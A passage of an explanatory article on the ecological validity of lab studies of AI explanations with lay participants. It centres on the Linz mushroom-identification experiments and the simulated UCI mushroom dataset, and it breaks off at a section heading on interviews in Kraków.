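# Ecological validity of laboratory studies of AI explanations with lay participants

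## What ecological validity means and why researchers use simple tasks

Many AI systems that classify or predict also display an explanation of why they arrived at their output. A program that flags a mole as suspicious, for example, may highlight the part of the photograph that most influenced its answer. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that builds and tests such explanations, mostly use experiments to find out whether explanations help people make better decisions. The participants are usually lay people, meaning they have no professional training in the task's domain, and the tasks are usually simple. In *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues had people online decide whether mushrooms were edible or poisonous with an AI assistant's help.

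The forager in such a study and a radiologist reading a scan both get an answer from a machine, perhaps with a reason attached, and both can go wrong by following bad advice or rejecting good advice. They differ in training, stakes, time pressure and how much they have to look at. Whether these differences undermine an inference from the forager to the radiologist depends on what is being inferred. Psychologists developed most of the vocabulary for arguing about this long before researchers tested AI explanations on crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online).

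### What participants see and what researchers measure

Explanations come in a handful of types. For a mushroom that the system has labelled poisonous, they might look like this:

- A feature attribution scores or highlights the parts of the input that mattered most to the output. A heatmap over the photograph might glow on the stem.
- An example-based explanation shows similar known cases, such as three photographs of death caps.
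- A rule gives conditions under which the system returns this answer: white gills and a ring on the stem, therefore poisonous.
- A counterfactual names a change that would have flipped the answer. With brown gills, the same mushroom would have come out edible.
- A concept-based explanation lists properties with human names that the system picked up, for example "warts" or "ring".
- Free text, which researchers often call a rationale, is a sentence or two of ordinary prose in support of the answer.

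*Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, a mushroom study by Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues, compared heatmaps, similar examples and concepts as explanations. *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans* (2024), also a mushroom study, covers attributions, rules and counterfactuals. The wider literature uses attributions heavily. Of the 29 decision tasks that Fok and Weld (2023) tabulate in *In Search of Verifiability*, 20 included some kind of feature attribution.

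Any of these explanations can misdescribe the system. Popular methods such as LIME and SHAP, which score features after the model has given its answer, only approximate what the model did. Researchers use "explanation correctness" to mean how accurately an explanation reflects what determined the output. A correct explanation can accompany a wrong answer, and vice versa.

The most common measure of whether explanations help is decision accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people rely on AI advice and found that 16 used it. But accuracy can rise even when explanations don't help people judge the advice. Suppose the AI is right on 16 of 20 cases and a participant would score 60 percent alone. By agreeing with the AI every time, the participant would score 80 percent without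 reading any explanations, so anything that makes people more likely to agree will seem to help. Researchers therefore also count overreliance, which is following the AI's advice when it is wrong (measured in 13 of the 22 studies), and underreliance, which is rejecting the advice when it is right (measured in 8).

A finer pair of measures requires participants to answer twice, before and after they see the advice. When the person starts out wrong and the AI is right, relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the right answer. When the person starts out right and the AI is wrong, relative self-reliance is the share in which the person keeps that answer. The docile participant scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, which describes the behavior much better than "80 percent accurate" does. Twenty of the 22 studies used this two-step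 procedure. It makes measurement convenient but is somewhat less realistic, since a doctor whose software marks the scan before she opens it never gives an unaided first answer.

Other measures leave out the decision altogether. In forward simulation, participants get the case and the explanation and must predict the AI's output, whether or not that output is correct. This tests whether they understand the system. It is a proxy task, meaning a simplified task that replaces the real decision. Experiments with pictures of meals have found that proxy tasks are a poor guide to how people then decide. Questionnaires on trust, understanding and satisfaction are even easier to run. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 papers with user studies and found that explanations tended to raise people's sense of understanding, but tests of their actual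 understanding gave mixed results. Trust ratings have a similar weakness because they measure an attitude, not whether people rely on the system. Raees and Papangelis note that people may have to rely on a system they do not much trust.

### Four kinds of validity

From the 1950s on, Donald Campbell and other methodologists distinguished internal, external and construct validity. Wilson, Westgate and Aronson (2025) give the current textbook account in *The Art of Experimentation in the Laboratory and Online*. Internal validity is how confidently a researcher can say that what she varied caused the difference she observed. A mushroom study loses internal validity if the group that saw explanations also had a longer introduction to mushrooms. Construct validity is how well the procedures and measures capture the concepts they stand for. A researcher who measures trust by counting how often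 participants agree with the AI may be measuring haste instead. External validity is how far a finding holds for other people, tasks and settings.

Ecological validity, in the sense relevant to explanation studies, is the degree to which a study's tasks, materials, people and setting resemble the situation its conclusions are about. Researchers often use the term interchangeably with external validity, as Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) document in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*. The distinction is useful because external validity concerns whether a finding holds elsewhere, which has to be tested, whereas anyone can judge resemblance from a description of the study's method.

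In practice, too, how closely a study resembles ordinary life can be a poor guide to whether its results generalize. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, people believed they were giving electric shocks to a stranger who made mistakes in a memory test, which resembles nothing in ordinary life. When Milgram moved the procedure from Yale to a shabby office in Bridgeport, Connecticut, compliance fell only slightly, and a partial replication 45 years later found very similar levels of obedience. Conversely, a study using one hospital's own doctors and software could match practice there in every detail and still produce results that hold nowhere else.

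Wilson and colleagues consider surface resemblance, which they call mundane realism, the least important kind of realism. They care more about psychological realism, the extent to which an experiment triggers the same mental processes as the situation outside the lab. In one of their examples, participants had 20 seconds to decide whether to let five mice receive a painful shock or press a button that would redirect it to a single mouse. Of those who thought the situation was real, 84 percent pressed the button. Of those who only read a description, 66 percent said they would. (No mouse received a shock.) Someone who judges photographs of mushrooms on a screen, and will eat none of them, is more like the participants who read the description than those who thought the situation was real.

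### Sampling situations as well as people

The idea behind ecological validity is older and stricter than the term's present use. Egon Brunswik, a psychologist at Berkeley, argued in the 1940s and 1950s for what he called representative design. Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, states its rule that researchers may generalise only to the people and circumstances they have sampled. Psychologists accepted the rule for people but ignored it for circumstances, which Brunswik called a double standard. Hammond gives the example of research on how accurately people judge the character of others. Experimenters would recruit fifty to several hundred judges, have them all judge the same person, and then report how well people judge others in general.

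The same reasoning applies to mushrooms. An experimenter who shows 500 participants the same ten photographs has a decent sample of people but only a small sample of mushrooms. If she chose the ten because the heatmaps looked sensible on them, they are not a representative sample of mushrooms.

Hammond reports two standing objections. The first is that nobody knows how to sample situations. He thought this was becoming less of a problem because experimenters could bring actual cases into the laboratory, for example by replaying recorded weather radar to forecasters or showing doctors stored medical displays. But the researcher still has to specify beforehand which features of the situation matter. The second objection is that many psychologists do not want to generalise beyond the experiment, and Hammond admitted an impasse on this point.

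The term "ecological validity" also came from Brunswik, who used it to mean the correlation between a cue that an organism can perceive and the thing in the environment that the cue indicates. For a forager, it would be something like the correlation between white gills and poison across the mushrooms of a particular forest. Hammond regarded the modern sense, in which an experiment "has" ecological validity if it looks like real life, as a corruption caused by ignorance. Holleman and colleagues largely agree, though more politely, and complain that researchers apply the phrase to experiments without giving any criteria. They recall a dispute from the end of the nineteenth century, when a critic named Mills dismissed Edward Thorndike's experiments on cats in puzzle boxes as unnatural. Thorndike replied that Mills had not pointed to a single concrete respect in which the boxes were unfit.

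They also doubt that "simple" and "complex" are properties of a stimulus. Vision scientists regard a blurry striped patch as about the simplest image there is because they can describe it in an equation, but a participant may find it odd. A radiologist may understand a straightforward chest X-ray at a glance, while a layperson would see a grey blur.

They recommend naming the particular context of interest instead of using the term "real world". By that standard, "clinical practice" is too vague a target for a study of explanations, but "a family doctor deciding whether to refer a patient with a mole, with the AI's answer on the screen from the start" is specific enough for a reader to check an experiment against it point by point.

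### When artificiality does no harm

The psychologist Douglas Mook gave the best-known defence of unrealistic experiments in his 1983 article *In Defense of External Invalidity*. He argued that many experimenters are not trying to estimate what happens outside the laboratory. They are testing a theory's prediction about what should happen in the laboratory, or showing that something can happen, even if it rarely does. Artificiality can even strengthen a result, when the effect appears under conditions that should have worked against it.

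Wilson and colleagues retell his example of Harry Harlow's infant monkeys. Harlow gave the infants two wire "mothers", one bare and one covered in terry cloth, and varied which one supplied milk. Theories of the time predicted that the infants would prefer whichever mother fed them, but they clung to the cloth one. This result counted against those theories even though wild monkeys never encounter wire mothers.

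Mook's argument can justify much of the research on explanations. If many lay participants follow wrong advice even when the task is easy, they have plenty of time and the explanation plainly does not fit the picture, that is worth knowing, and the ease of the task makes it more striking. But the argument does not support generalising the size of an effect. If an experiment finds that similar examples cut overreliance by ten percentage points, Mook's argument gives no reason to expect the same reduction in a clinic, or even in another mushroom study with different mushrooms.

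Wilson and colleagues find Mook persuasive but caution that external validity "should never be completely forgotten". Harlow's result matters because attachment also matters outside cages. In explanation research, authors rarely make clear which kind of claim they are making. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments with AI assistance, found that researchers often neither justify their choice of task nor indicate how far their results should generalise.

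### Three levels of evaluation

Researchers in explainable AI face a similar choice between laboratory and field. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed three levels of evaluation that most later work has adopted.

Application-grounded evaluation tests real users on the real task, or on a shortened part of it, such as doctors making diagnoses with or without the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim want a demanding comparison with how well explanations written by humans help other humans do the same task. Human-grounded evaluation uses simplified tasks that keep "the essence of the target application" and that lay people can do. These include forward simulation, counterfactual simulation, in which participants work out what change to the input would produce a different output, and choosing which of two explanations seems better.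 Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people. Researchers compute a property that is supposed to go with good explanations, such as how few features they mention, and this makes sense only if earlier experiments with people have shown that the property matters. Rong and colleagues cite a count in which only about 20 percent of evaluations involve human subjects.

In human-grounded evaluation, a simplified task must preserve the "essence" of the real one, but Doshi-Velez and Kim treat what that essence consists of as an open problem. They guess that it may include how much time the user has, how experienced the user is, whether the user needs the reason for a single decision or a picture of the whole model, and which part of the problem the designers left unspecified. On this view, subject matter is not decisive. They pair preventing medical errors at the bedside with detecting abusive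 language on social media, because both call for a quick decision about a single case. A mushroom task could in principle stand in for a bedside decision on the same grounds. But their list also includes user experience, in which lay participants and clinicians differ by definition.

Some researchers deliberately use extremely simplified tasks. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), participants assessed recommendations of recipes and medicines for aliens, so that nobody could use prior knowledge. The recipes were meant to feel like a low-risk choice and the medicines like a high-risk one, while the inputs and outputs were exactly parallel. This design gives very strong control over what participants know, but it also removes the prior knowledge that a specialist would rely on most.

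### Why the tasks that allow measurement are unlike the clinic

Lay participants are cheaper than doctors and there are more of them, and researchers often say so. There is a further reason for simple tasks that would remain if money were no object. It runs in steps:

1. To measure whether people use an explanation well, the researcher needs an assessable explanation, one whose soundness participants can check with the knowledge and materials at hand. If they cannot check it, their acceptance or rejection of the advice shows how trusting they are and little else.
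2. Lay people can check an explanation only in a domain they grasp.
3. The domains that lay people grasp tend to be low-dimensional. A few features that a person can hold in mind describe each case, and the cues are familiar ones such as colour and shape.
4. Specialised settings lack these properties. A scan or a patient record has many dimensions, and the cues mean nothing without training.

So the features that make the effect measurable are the ones that separate the experiment from the setting people care about.

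Fok and Weld supply the argument for the first step, in a slightly different form. They hold that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. In their main example, an AI claims that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, the user must either solve the maze or take the claim on faith, but if the AI draws the path, the user can trace it in seconds. In their table of 29 tasks, explanations allowed verification in five, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The pair did so in only three other tasks, where the AI's answer and confidence score gave the same benefit without an explanation. This fit is suspiciously perfect, and it is weaker evidence than it looks because Fok and Weld sorted the tasks themselves after the outcomes had been published. Their notion also differs from the one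 in step 1. A participant might see that a heatmap sensibly highlights the stem, where a mycologist would look, and still be unable to tell whether the mushroom is poisonous.

*Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) provides direct evidence for the second step. Participants judged whether a classifier had labelled images correctly, in a familiar set and in a set of characters from Kannada, a South Indian script. With Kannada, they rated both correct and incorrect items closer to the middle of the five-point scale and had major difficulty spotting the misclassified ones. Familiarity had a very large effect (a partial eta squared of 0.77, where 1 would mean that it accounted for all the variation left over from other effects). Participants also rated explanations as more helpful when the task was easy for them, perhaps only because they could already see that the answer was right.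 In an unfamiliar domain, then, lay people miss errors that a study of overreliance needs them to have some chance of catching.

Researchers' choice of material shows the third and fourth steps. *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans* used mushrooms partly because a large audience understands them. In a single experiment, *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) used two tasks that most people cannot do but can quickly learn, telling male from female monarch butterflies and telling monarchs from viceroys. It also used a task that called for medical training, telling lobar pneumonia from a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray. For that task, the researchers relied on what doctors had learned in medical school and treated students as lay people.

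The argument has gaps. Step 3 describes only a tendency, since the solution to an enormous maze can still be easy to check, and so can the answer to a factual question when the AI quotes a trustworthy source. Step 2 leaves room for teaching, which is why the butterflies are interesting. A short lesson may let a lay participant check the AI's reasons against her own knowledge, something like a specialist would. If so, a lay study can preserve the relation between user and case even though it changes both, and this would be psychological realism in the sense that Wilson and colleagues recommend. However, Fok and Weld count medical applications among the tasks where the usual explanations do not let anyone verify the AI's answer. Only experiments with both lay participants and specialists can settle whether five minutes' training prepares a participant to judge a butterfly the way a radiologist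 judges a scan.

Such experiments are rare. Of the 22 reliance studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed in April 2026, 20 used lay users or crowd workers. Samples averaged about 309 people but varied widely in size. In 45 percent of the studies, the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise. Seven studies simulated the AI instead of building one, and only half of the 22 listed lay participants or irrelevant tasks as a limitation. The review covers a small part of the literature because Raees and Papangelis kept only peer-reviewed experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance, 22 of 729 search results. However, that part includes the studies that measure reliance most carefully.

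Participants with no stake in a task may also try less hard. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) criticizes experiments in which crowd workers decide on college admissions, which is not and never will be their job. It also reports that the studies with the most consistent findings typically had realistic tasks that matched the users' own work. Realism may explain this, or teams that make the effort to find real users may also build better systems.

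*Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* points to the availability of data to explain how researchers choose tasks. Many experiments ask people to predict whether a defendant will reoffend because court records are easy to obtain. Hiring gets little attention for lack of a dataset, although the public worries just as much about AI there. Brunswik's double standard persists in this field in a slightly altered form, since researchers recruit hundreds of participants but study whatever situations have downloadable data.

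## The mushroom-picking experiments in Linz

Benedikt Leichtmann, Christina Humer, Andreas Hinterreiter, Marc Streit and Martina Mara, a team of psychologists and computer scientists at Johannes Kepler University Linz in Austria, wanted to know whether explanations change how people trust and use an AI's predictions. They worked out what a suitable task would need, chose mushroom hunting before they had any data for it, and then trained an image classifier for the task. They ran three experiments, two online and one in an artificial forest at an art festival, and collected usable data from 1,239 participants in all. The task stayed much the same, while the setting, the participants and the explanations changed.

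### Why mushrooms

Psychologists hold that they can study trust only where people are to some degree vulnerable and uncertain, so the task had to involve some risk. *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* (XAI stands for explainable AI) explains why the team chose mushrooms. Many edible species have poisonous lookalikes, such as the parasol mushroom, which resembles the death cap, about 30 grams of which will kill. People can relate to the task, since mushroom hunting is popular in Austria, Germany and most of central and northern Europe. The task is also visual, so an image classifier can attempt it. The team made a large concession here, because reliable identification requires smell, taste and consistency as well, which an app cannot get from a photograph.

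Another advantage of mushrooms is that apps already identify them from photographs, and many of the potential users are amateurs. Readers can therefore compare the experiments with a specific situation, an amateur using such an app in the woods, where lay people are the actual users rather than stand-ins for specialists. Applying the results to radiologists requires a separate argument.

### An app that makes mistakes

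Participants in the first online experiment imagined that they were collecting mushrooms for a stew with the help of a phone app called Forestly. The app was fictitious, but the AI behind it was real. The team took ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network already trained on a large general collection of photographs, and trained it further on several thousand pictures of mushrooms. They made sure it was "bad enough" to misclassify some mushrooms, so that participants would have errors to catch.

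For each photograph, Forestly displayed a ranked list of possible species, each with a percentage and a note of whether it is edible, and an overall edibility score that combined the list. The percentages came from dropout, a technique that runs the same photograph through the network repeatedly with a random part of the network switched off each time, and uses the variation between runs to estimate the uncertainty of the network's predictions. The edibility notes were always correct, so the app could mislead people only by getting the species wrong.

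Half of the participants also saw two kinds of explanation. One was an example photograph for each listed species, chosen because the network's internal representation of it was closest to that of the photograph being identified. The other was a heatmap made with Grad-CAM, a widely used feature attribution method. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly each pattern detector in a late layer of the network affects the score for the predicted species. It then adds up the detectors' responses at each location in the image, giving more weight to the more influential detectors.

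The team thought that knowing how the system works in general might also help people understand it, so they gave half of the participants a lesson on that and half of them explanations. One group got neither, one only the lesson, one only the explanations, and one both. In this 2 × 2 design every participant counts towards both comparisons, so 410 people give roughly 205 against 205 for the explanations and the same for the lesson. The drawback is that there was room for only one version of each, since a second kind of explanation would have split the groups again. The experiment therefore tested one particular combination of heatmap, similar images and layout as a package.

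Before judging any mushrooms, participants took a test of AI knowledge and a test of mushroom knowledge that the team had written with mycologists from Austria and Germany. For each photograph they said whether the mushroom was edible and whether they would pick it, and then rated their trust in the app. The team asked both questions because they thought people might be more cautious about picking a mushroom than about calling it edible.

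Leichtmann and colleagues found that participants who saw explanations made significantly more correct decisions, and that their trust was more appropriate. Neither the lesson nor participants' knowledge of mushrooms or of AI had a detectable effect.

It is easy to see why the lesson failed, since knowing roughly how a classifier works does not help people judge whether it has mistaken a particular death cap for a parasol. The result for mushroom knowledge is harder to reconcile with the usual argument for simple tasks, which assumes that people check an AI's reasons against what they know. Perhaps the sample had too few people who knew mushrooms well to show a difference, or the lookalikes were too hard for anyone but a mycologist.

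The similar images may also have supplied the missing knowledge. Somebody who has never heard of a parasol can still compare the photograph with the app's images of a parasol and a death cap and see which it is more like. In that case the images worked like a page from a field guide, and participants were learning more about mushrooms than about the AI. The group without explanations had only the species' names. A comparison group that saw an ordinary photograph of each listed species, chosen without regard to the network, would show how much of the gain came from seeing what the species look like, but none of the Linz experiments included one.

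None of the experiments had a group that judged the mushrooms without the app, either. So they can show that people did better with Forestly's explanations than without them, but not that people did better with the app than on their own. Participants also saw the photograph and the app's answer together. This avoids artificially making people answer twice, but foragers have usually looked closely at a mushroom before they photograph it.

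### An indoor forest

In 2021 the team took the experiment to Ars Electronica, a yearly festival of art, technology and society in Linz, to see whether the result would hold with festival visitors in a more engaging setting. Stage builders put up an indoor forest designed by the artist Birke van Maartens. Visitors walked on wood chips among 80 potted ferns and ivies and about 30 large branches that stood in for trees. Hidden loudspeakers played Austrian birdsong, wind and a stream, and dispensers gave off vapour that smelled of fir, spruce and pine.

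Each visitor carried a tablet and searched for ten model mushrooms with QR codes. Scanning a code brought up one of the tasks from the online experiment, and only one of the two groups saw explanations. The team dropped the lesson, shortened the knowledge tests, and kept only the ten mushrooms with the most variance in a pilot study. According to Ars Electronica, players had to fill a digital basket with as many types of mushroom as possible and keep the inedible and poisonous ones out.

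At the end, the tablet showed how the stew had turned out. Players who had picked all the edible mushrooms and no poisonous ones had made a great stew, and those who had picked only some of the edible ones had made a decent one. Players who had picked even one poisonous mushroom had to order pizza instead, and if the basket was empty, the dinner guests went hungry.

Of 466 visitors, 328 provided usable data. Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2023) report in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence improves human decision-making* that participants given explanations again did better at both judging edibility and deciding what to pick. This time, however, the explanations had no significant effect on trust or on acceptance of the app.

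The gain in accuracy therefore persisted in different surroundings, with participants recruited in a different way, and despite any distraction from birdsong and other visitors. That answers one common complaint about online experiments, that people sitting at home for a small payment are hardly trying. But the team added realism to the parts of the situation that carry no information about whether a mushroom is poisonous. After scanning a model, a visitor judged a photograph on the same interface that the online participants had used. Ars Electronica describes a later, shorter version in which each scan brings up a photo of a real mushroom, and the player decides from that. The models were there only to be found, and examining them would not have helped. The smells came from the trees, whereas a forager learns something from the smell of the mushroom.

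*Advancing Human-AI Research*, the abstract of a conference talk about the project, lists replication in "real-world settings" as a contribution that should improve mundane realism and ecological validity. The claim about mundane realism is fair, since an indoor forest resembles a forest more than a browser window does. But "real-world" overstates the realism of a room with fragrance dispensers, and if ecological validity covers tasks and materials as well as settings, only the setting became more realistic. The abstract also lists immersion and play as ways to keep participants motivated. This seems the better argument, since motivation can change how people think about a case, but wanting a good end screen in a game is only partly the same as wanting to stay alive.

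The missing effect on trust is hard to interpret because the team changed the place, the participants, the game, the number of mushrooms and the length of the tests all at once. With about 164 people per group instead of 205, the festival experiment was also a little more likely to miss a small effect. Visitors may have been rating the outing along with the app. The team acknowledges that effects that did not replicate may have been false positives, or may depend on very specific conditions. Either way, a designer could not have relied on the first experiment to predict trust ratings at the festival.

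The team excluded people who had played together, such as parents with children. This makes sense for studying how individuals decide, but plenty of people go mushroom hunting in company, and asking the person next to you is a natural way to check an app. Some visitors also ran out of time. If reading the explanations slowed people down, more slow players may have dropped out of the group that saw explanations than out of the other, and the two groups would no longer be quite comparable.

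### Heatmaps, similar images and labelled concepts

The package had now worked twice, but nobody knew which part was responsible. Most forest visitors who had seen explanations had told the team afterwards that they mainly looked at the similar images, and the team had the impression that most people struggled to understand or use the heatmap.

Humer and colleagues therefore recruited 501 people online and split them into four groups, which saw similar images, heatmaps, labelled concepts or no explanation. The labelled concepts were new, added because a heatmap marks a region without naming anything in it. The team drew on network dissection, a method for finding what individual units inside a network respond to. For each classification they picked the most important units, gave each a label that made sense for mushrooms, and showed the label with a map of where in the photograph the unit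 had been active. Participants played the game from the festival, without the scanning, and saw the mushrooms in random order.

Similar images improved decisions the most. Heatmaps, by far the best established of the three, were less useful than their popularity might suggest. But the effects varied from mushroom to mushroom, which the team had partly expected.

While browsing hundreds of predictions to find material for the first experiment, the researchers had noticed that some explanations made a prediction look sound, while others, such as a heatmap that highlights the background instead of the mushroom, made it look suspicious. They called the first kind reassuring and the second concerning, classified the explanations for their chosen mushrooms, and included some of each kind.

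Suppose Forestly misidentifies a death cap as a parasol and shows the participant the parasol it retrieves as the closest match. If that parasol has an obviously different cap, she has reason to doubt the app. If it looks almost identical, the explanation will encourage her to eat a death cap. When the app is right, a close match settles needless doubts and a poor match creates them. As the team had predicted, similar images and labelled concepts worked particularly well when a reassuring explanation accompanied a right answer or a concerning one accompanied a wrong answer.

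These results call for caution for two reasons. First, the team classified the explanations themselves, and they knew which predictions were wrong because they had picked the mushrooms partly on that basis. Knowing that a prediction is wrong can easily make its explanation seem more worrying, so raters who did not know would have been a useful check. Second, there were very few mushrooms of each sort, and only two combined a wrong prediction with concerning similar images. Participants who saw the similar images did much better on those two than the other groups did, but two mushrooms are too few to separate the effect of a concerning explanation from the effects of their other peculiarities. Recruiting more participants would not solve this problem, which Brunswik's representative design was meant to address.

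The Linz results look less typical beside the wider literature. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled experiments with 7,706 participants that compared AI advice plus explanations with AI advice alone, including all three from Linz. Explanations raised the average score by a standardised mean difference of 0.09, or about a tenth of the spread between participants. The difference was 0.05 and not significant in studies at low risk of bias, and 0.28 in those at high risk. In Haag's assessment, excluding more than 10 percent of participants from the analysis can count against a study. The festival analysis excluded about 30 percent of visitors.

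Haag also found no significant difference between types of explanation. Feature attributions scored 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. This does not clearly contradict the finding that similar images help most, because Haag classifies the first two Linz experiments as feature attribution, although participants in both saw heatmaps together with similar images. The third experiment suggests that the images helped more than the heatmaps.

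The two results could also both be right for a substantive reason. Haag argues that an explanation helps when it presents information in a form that suits the task. Identifying a mushroom from a photograph is largely a matter of matching pictures, and similar images give people pictures to match. A loan officer who looks at three similar applicants cannot decide by comparing pictures. So the Linz ranking probably holds for tasks that people can solve by visual comparison, and there is little reason to expect it elsewhere.

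### What the photographs and the game left out

An actual app, like Forestly, has only a photograph to work with, but its user has the mushroom. She can smell it, turn it over and feel how firm it is, and this extra evidence gives her a strong reason to overrule the app. Participants in Linz saw the same picture that the classifier had processed, and could judge the classifier's answer only by using their general knowledge and the explanation.

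It is hard to say which way the use of photographs biases the result. Explanations may look more valuable in the experiment than they would be in the woods, where smelling a mushroom might be enough to judge it. Or they may look less valuable, because a forager who sees a heatmap highlight the stem can examine the real stem. The photographs may also have been better than average, since mycological societies in Austria and Germany supplied pictures for the project, and their members presumably know which parts of a mushroom to show. An amateur's photograph taken in bad light would be harder to classify and might produce stranger explanations.

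The team chose mushrooms because trust requires vulnerability and uncertainty. Participants were really uncertain, but the danger was imaginary, and a player who poisoned the stew saw a drawing of it giving off green vapour and skulls. As the team remark, real poisonous stews give no such signal, and with many mushrooms the diner can't taste anything wrong before it is too late. The project came closest to the real consequence in a questionnaire used at the festival and in the third experiment. Participants imagined giving a friend a mushroom on the AI's recommendation and the friend then suffering nausea, vomiting and diarrhoea. They then said how much they themselves, the AI, its developers and the friend were each to blame.

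Real danger would presumably make people leave more mushrooms in the ground, but it is less clear whether it would also make explanations more useful. Frightened foragers might study every explanation closely, or they might reject anything doubtful whatever the app displayed. Participants said whether each mushroom was edible and whether they would pick it. Their answers offer some evidence of how seriously they took the pretence, since a person who calls a mushroom edible but still leaves it behind is acting as if a mistake could harm them.

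Decision accuracy is also an odd measure for this task, because it counts leaving a good parasol in the ground and picking a death cap as equal mistakes. If five of ten mushrooms are poisonous, someone who picks nothing scores 50 percent and is unharmed, while someone who picks all five edible ones and one death cap scores 90 percent and may die. The game's end screens reflected this difference, since a single poisonous mushroom ruined the result. But a gain in average accuracy could come entirely from people picking more edible mushrooms. A claim about safety should rest on how many poisonous mushrooms people picked with and without explanations.

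### How the choice of mushrooms sets the average

The team selected the mushrooms for these experiments by design, so they don't represent what grows in Austrian forests or what people photograph there. For the first experiment, the team used only species with known lookalikes, to increase the risk of wrong classifications. They then balanced right and wrong predictions, well-known and obscure species, and "edible" and "poisonous" verdicts from the app. For the festival they kept the ten mushrooms with the most variance, and for the third experiment they included both reassuring and concerning explanations.

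These decisions are all sensible if the aim is to detect an effect. If each answer is either right or wrong and a share *p* of participants get a mushroom right, the variance of the answers is *p*(1 − *p*). It peaks at 0.25, when people split evenly, and falls to about 0.05 when 95 percent are right. High-variance mushrooms are therefore the ones that divide people, and explanations have the most room to change the outcome on those. If explanations raise accuracy by 10 points on such mushrooms and by nothing on obvious ones, an experiment using only divisive mushrooms will show a gain of 10 points. On a walk where one mushroom in five is divisive and the rest are obvious, the gain is 2 points, which is the relevant figure for mushroom hunting.

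The mix of right and wrong predictions matters in the same way, and here selection can raise or lower the average. The table uses invented numbers. Its second column gives the explanation's assumed effect on accuracy, in percentage points, which stays fixed while only the mix of mushrooms changes.

| App's answer and explanation | Effect of explanation | Experiment with even mix | Experiment with mostly helpful explanations | App in ordinary use |
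|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, reassuring | +2 | 25% | 40% | 80% |
| Right, concerning | −10 | 25% | 10% | 15% |
| Wrong, concerning | +25 | 25% | 40% | 2% |
| Wrong, reassuring | −15 | 25% | 10% | 3% |
| **Average effect** | | **+0.5** | **+8.3** | **+0.2** |

The average gain is half a point, eight points or almost nothing, depending on the column, even though the same people react in the same way to the same kinds of explanation. In the last column the app is right 95 percent of the time, so concerning explanations can expose few errors, and needless doubts about right answers cancel most of the benefit.

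As a related limit, the team acknowledge that they used one model with a fixed accuracy, and that how much users trust it may depend on its accuracy and on whether and how they learn of it. But the error rate participants saw was the rate among the mushrooms the team had selected, and the team could set that rate as they liked.

Even the ranking of the explanation types could depend on which mushrooms were used. The team rated each type separately for each mushroom, so a mushroom with a worrying heatmap could have reassuring similar images. With a different set of mushrooms, the heatmaps could have exposed more wrong answers.

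The Linz experiments measure how people respond to a reassuring or concerning explanation of a right or wrong answer, but not how often each combination occurs in use. Measuring that would not require participants. Researchers could draw a random sample of the photographs that users submit to a mushroom app, run the classifier and the explanation method on them, and have raters who do not know the right answers judge which explanations look concerning. The Linz results, which the team show separately for each mushroom, could then be weighted by these frequencies. The weighted figure would still be shaky, though, because only two mushrooms fall into the combination that matters most for safety.

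## Mushrooms as tables of attributes: studies in Kraków and Singapore

Participants in Linz judged photographs of mushrooms. Teams in Kraków and Singapore instead presented each mushroom as a row in a table, with entries such as cap 7 cm wide, gills white, and ring present. A row gives the researcher far more control than a photograph, because she knows all the information available to the participant and the AI, and she can delete columns. Both teams took their rows from the same public dataset. The Kraków team kept every column, while the Singapore team kept six and renamed the answers.

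### A dataset with no specimens in it

The dataset comes from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, an archive that researchers use to test machine-learning methods. It has 61,069 records, each with 20 physical attributes and a label, edible or poisonous. Mushrooms of unknown edibility count as poisonous. The documentation for the *Secondary Mushroom Dataset* (2023) describes the records as "hypothetical mushrooms", 353 for each of 173 species, and says their values were randomly generated, so none of them describes a real specimen.

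Wagner, Heider and Hattab (2021), in *Mushroom data creation, curation, and simulation to support classification tasks*, explain how they made the records. They wrote a program that searched each species' entry in the electronic edition of a field guide, *Mushrooms and Toadstools*, for phrases about the cap, gills, stem and so on, and stored the possible values for each attribute as a set. To create a single mushroom, they drew one value at random from each set. The guide describes the cap of the fly agaric as shiny and grooved, so a simulated fly agaric has a cap that is either shiny or grooved, never both. For cap diameter, stem height and stem width, they drew from a bell curve fitted to the range in the guide. They made the three sizes rise and fall together, assuming correlations of 0.5 and 0.7 for every species.

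Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation draws cap shape and surface independently, although real caps are often smooth and rounded when young and flatter and drier with age. The simulation can therefore combine features of young and old mushrooms. It also omits smell, because the guide's text had too little about it. This is a large loss, since smell alone had a correlation of 0.91 with edibility in a 1987 mushroom dataset, while no single attribute in the new data has a correlation above 0.2. Wagner and colleagues also point out that many field guides warn against using simple rules to decide whether a mushroom is edible.

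Classifiers nevertheless do extremely well on these records. One of the methods that Wagner and colleagues tried made no errors, and the Kraków model was right 99.97 percent of the time. The way researchers split the data probably explains much of this. The Kraków team trained on a random 70 percent of the records and tested on the rest, which puts roughly 247 simulated fly agarics in the training set and another 106 in the test set. The score therefore measures how well the model recognises more examples of species it was trained on. To test it on unfamiliar species, the team would have had to keep all the records of some species out of the training set.

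The Kraków papers describe the data as a mixture of real and hypothetical observations. The makers' own account of the data shows that this is a mistake. The only real observations are those behind the field guide.

### Interviews in Kraków

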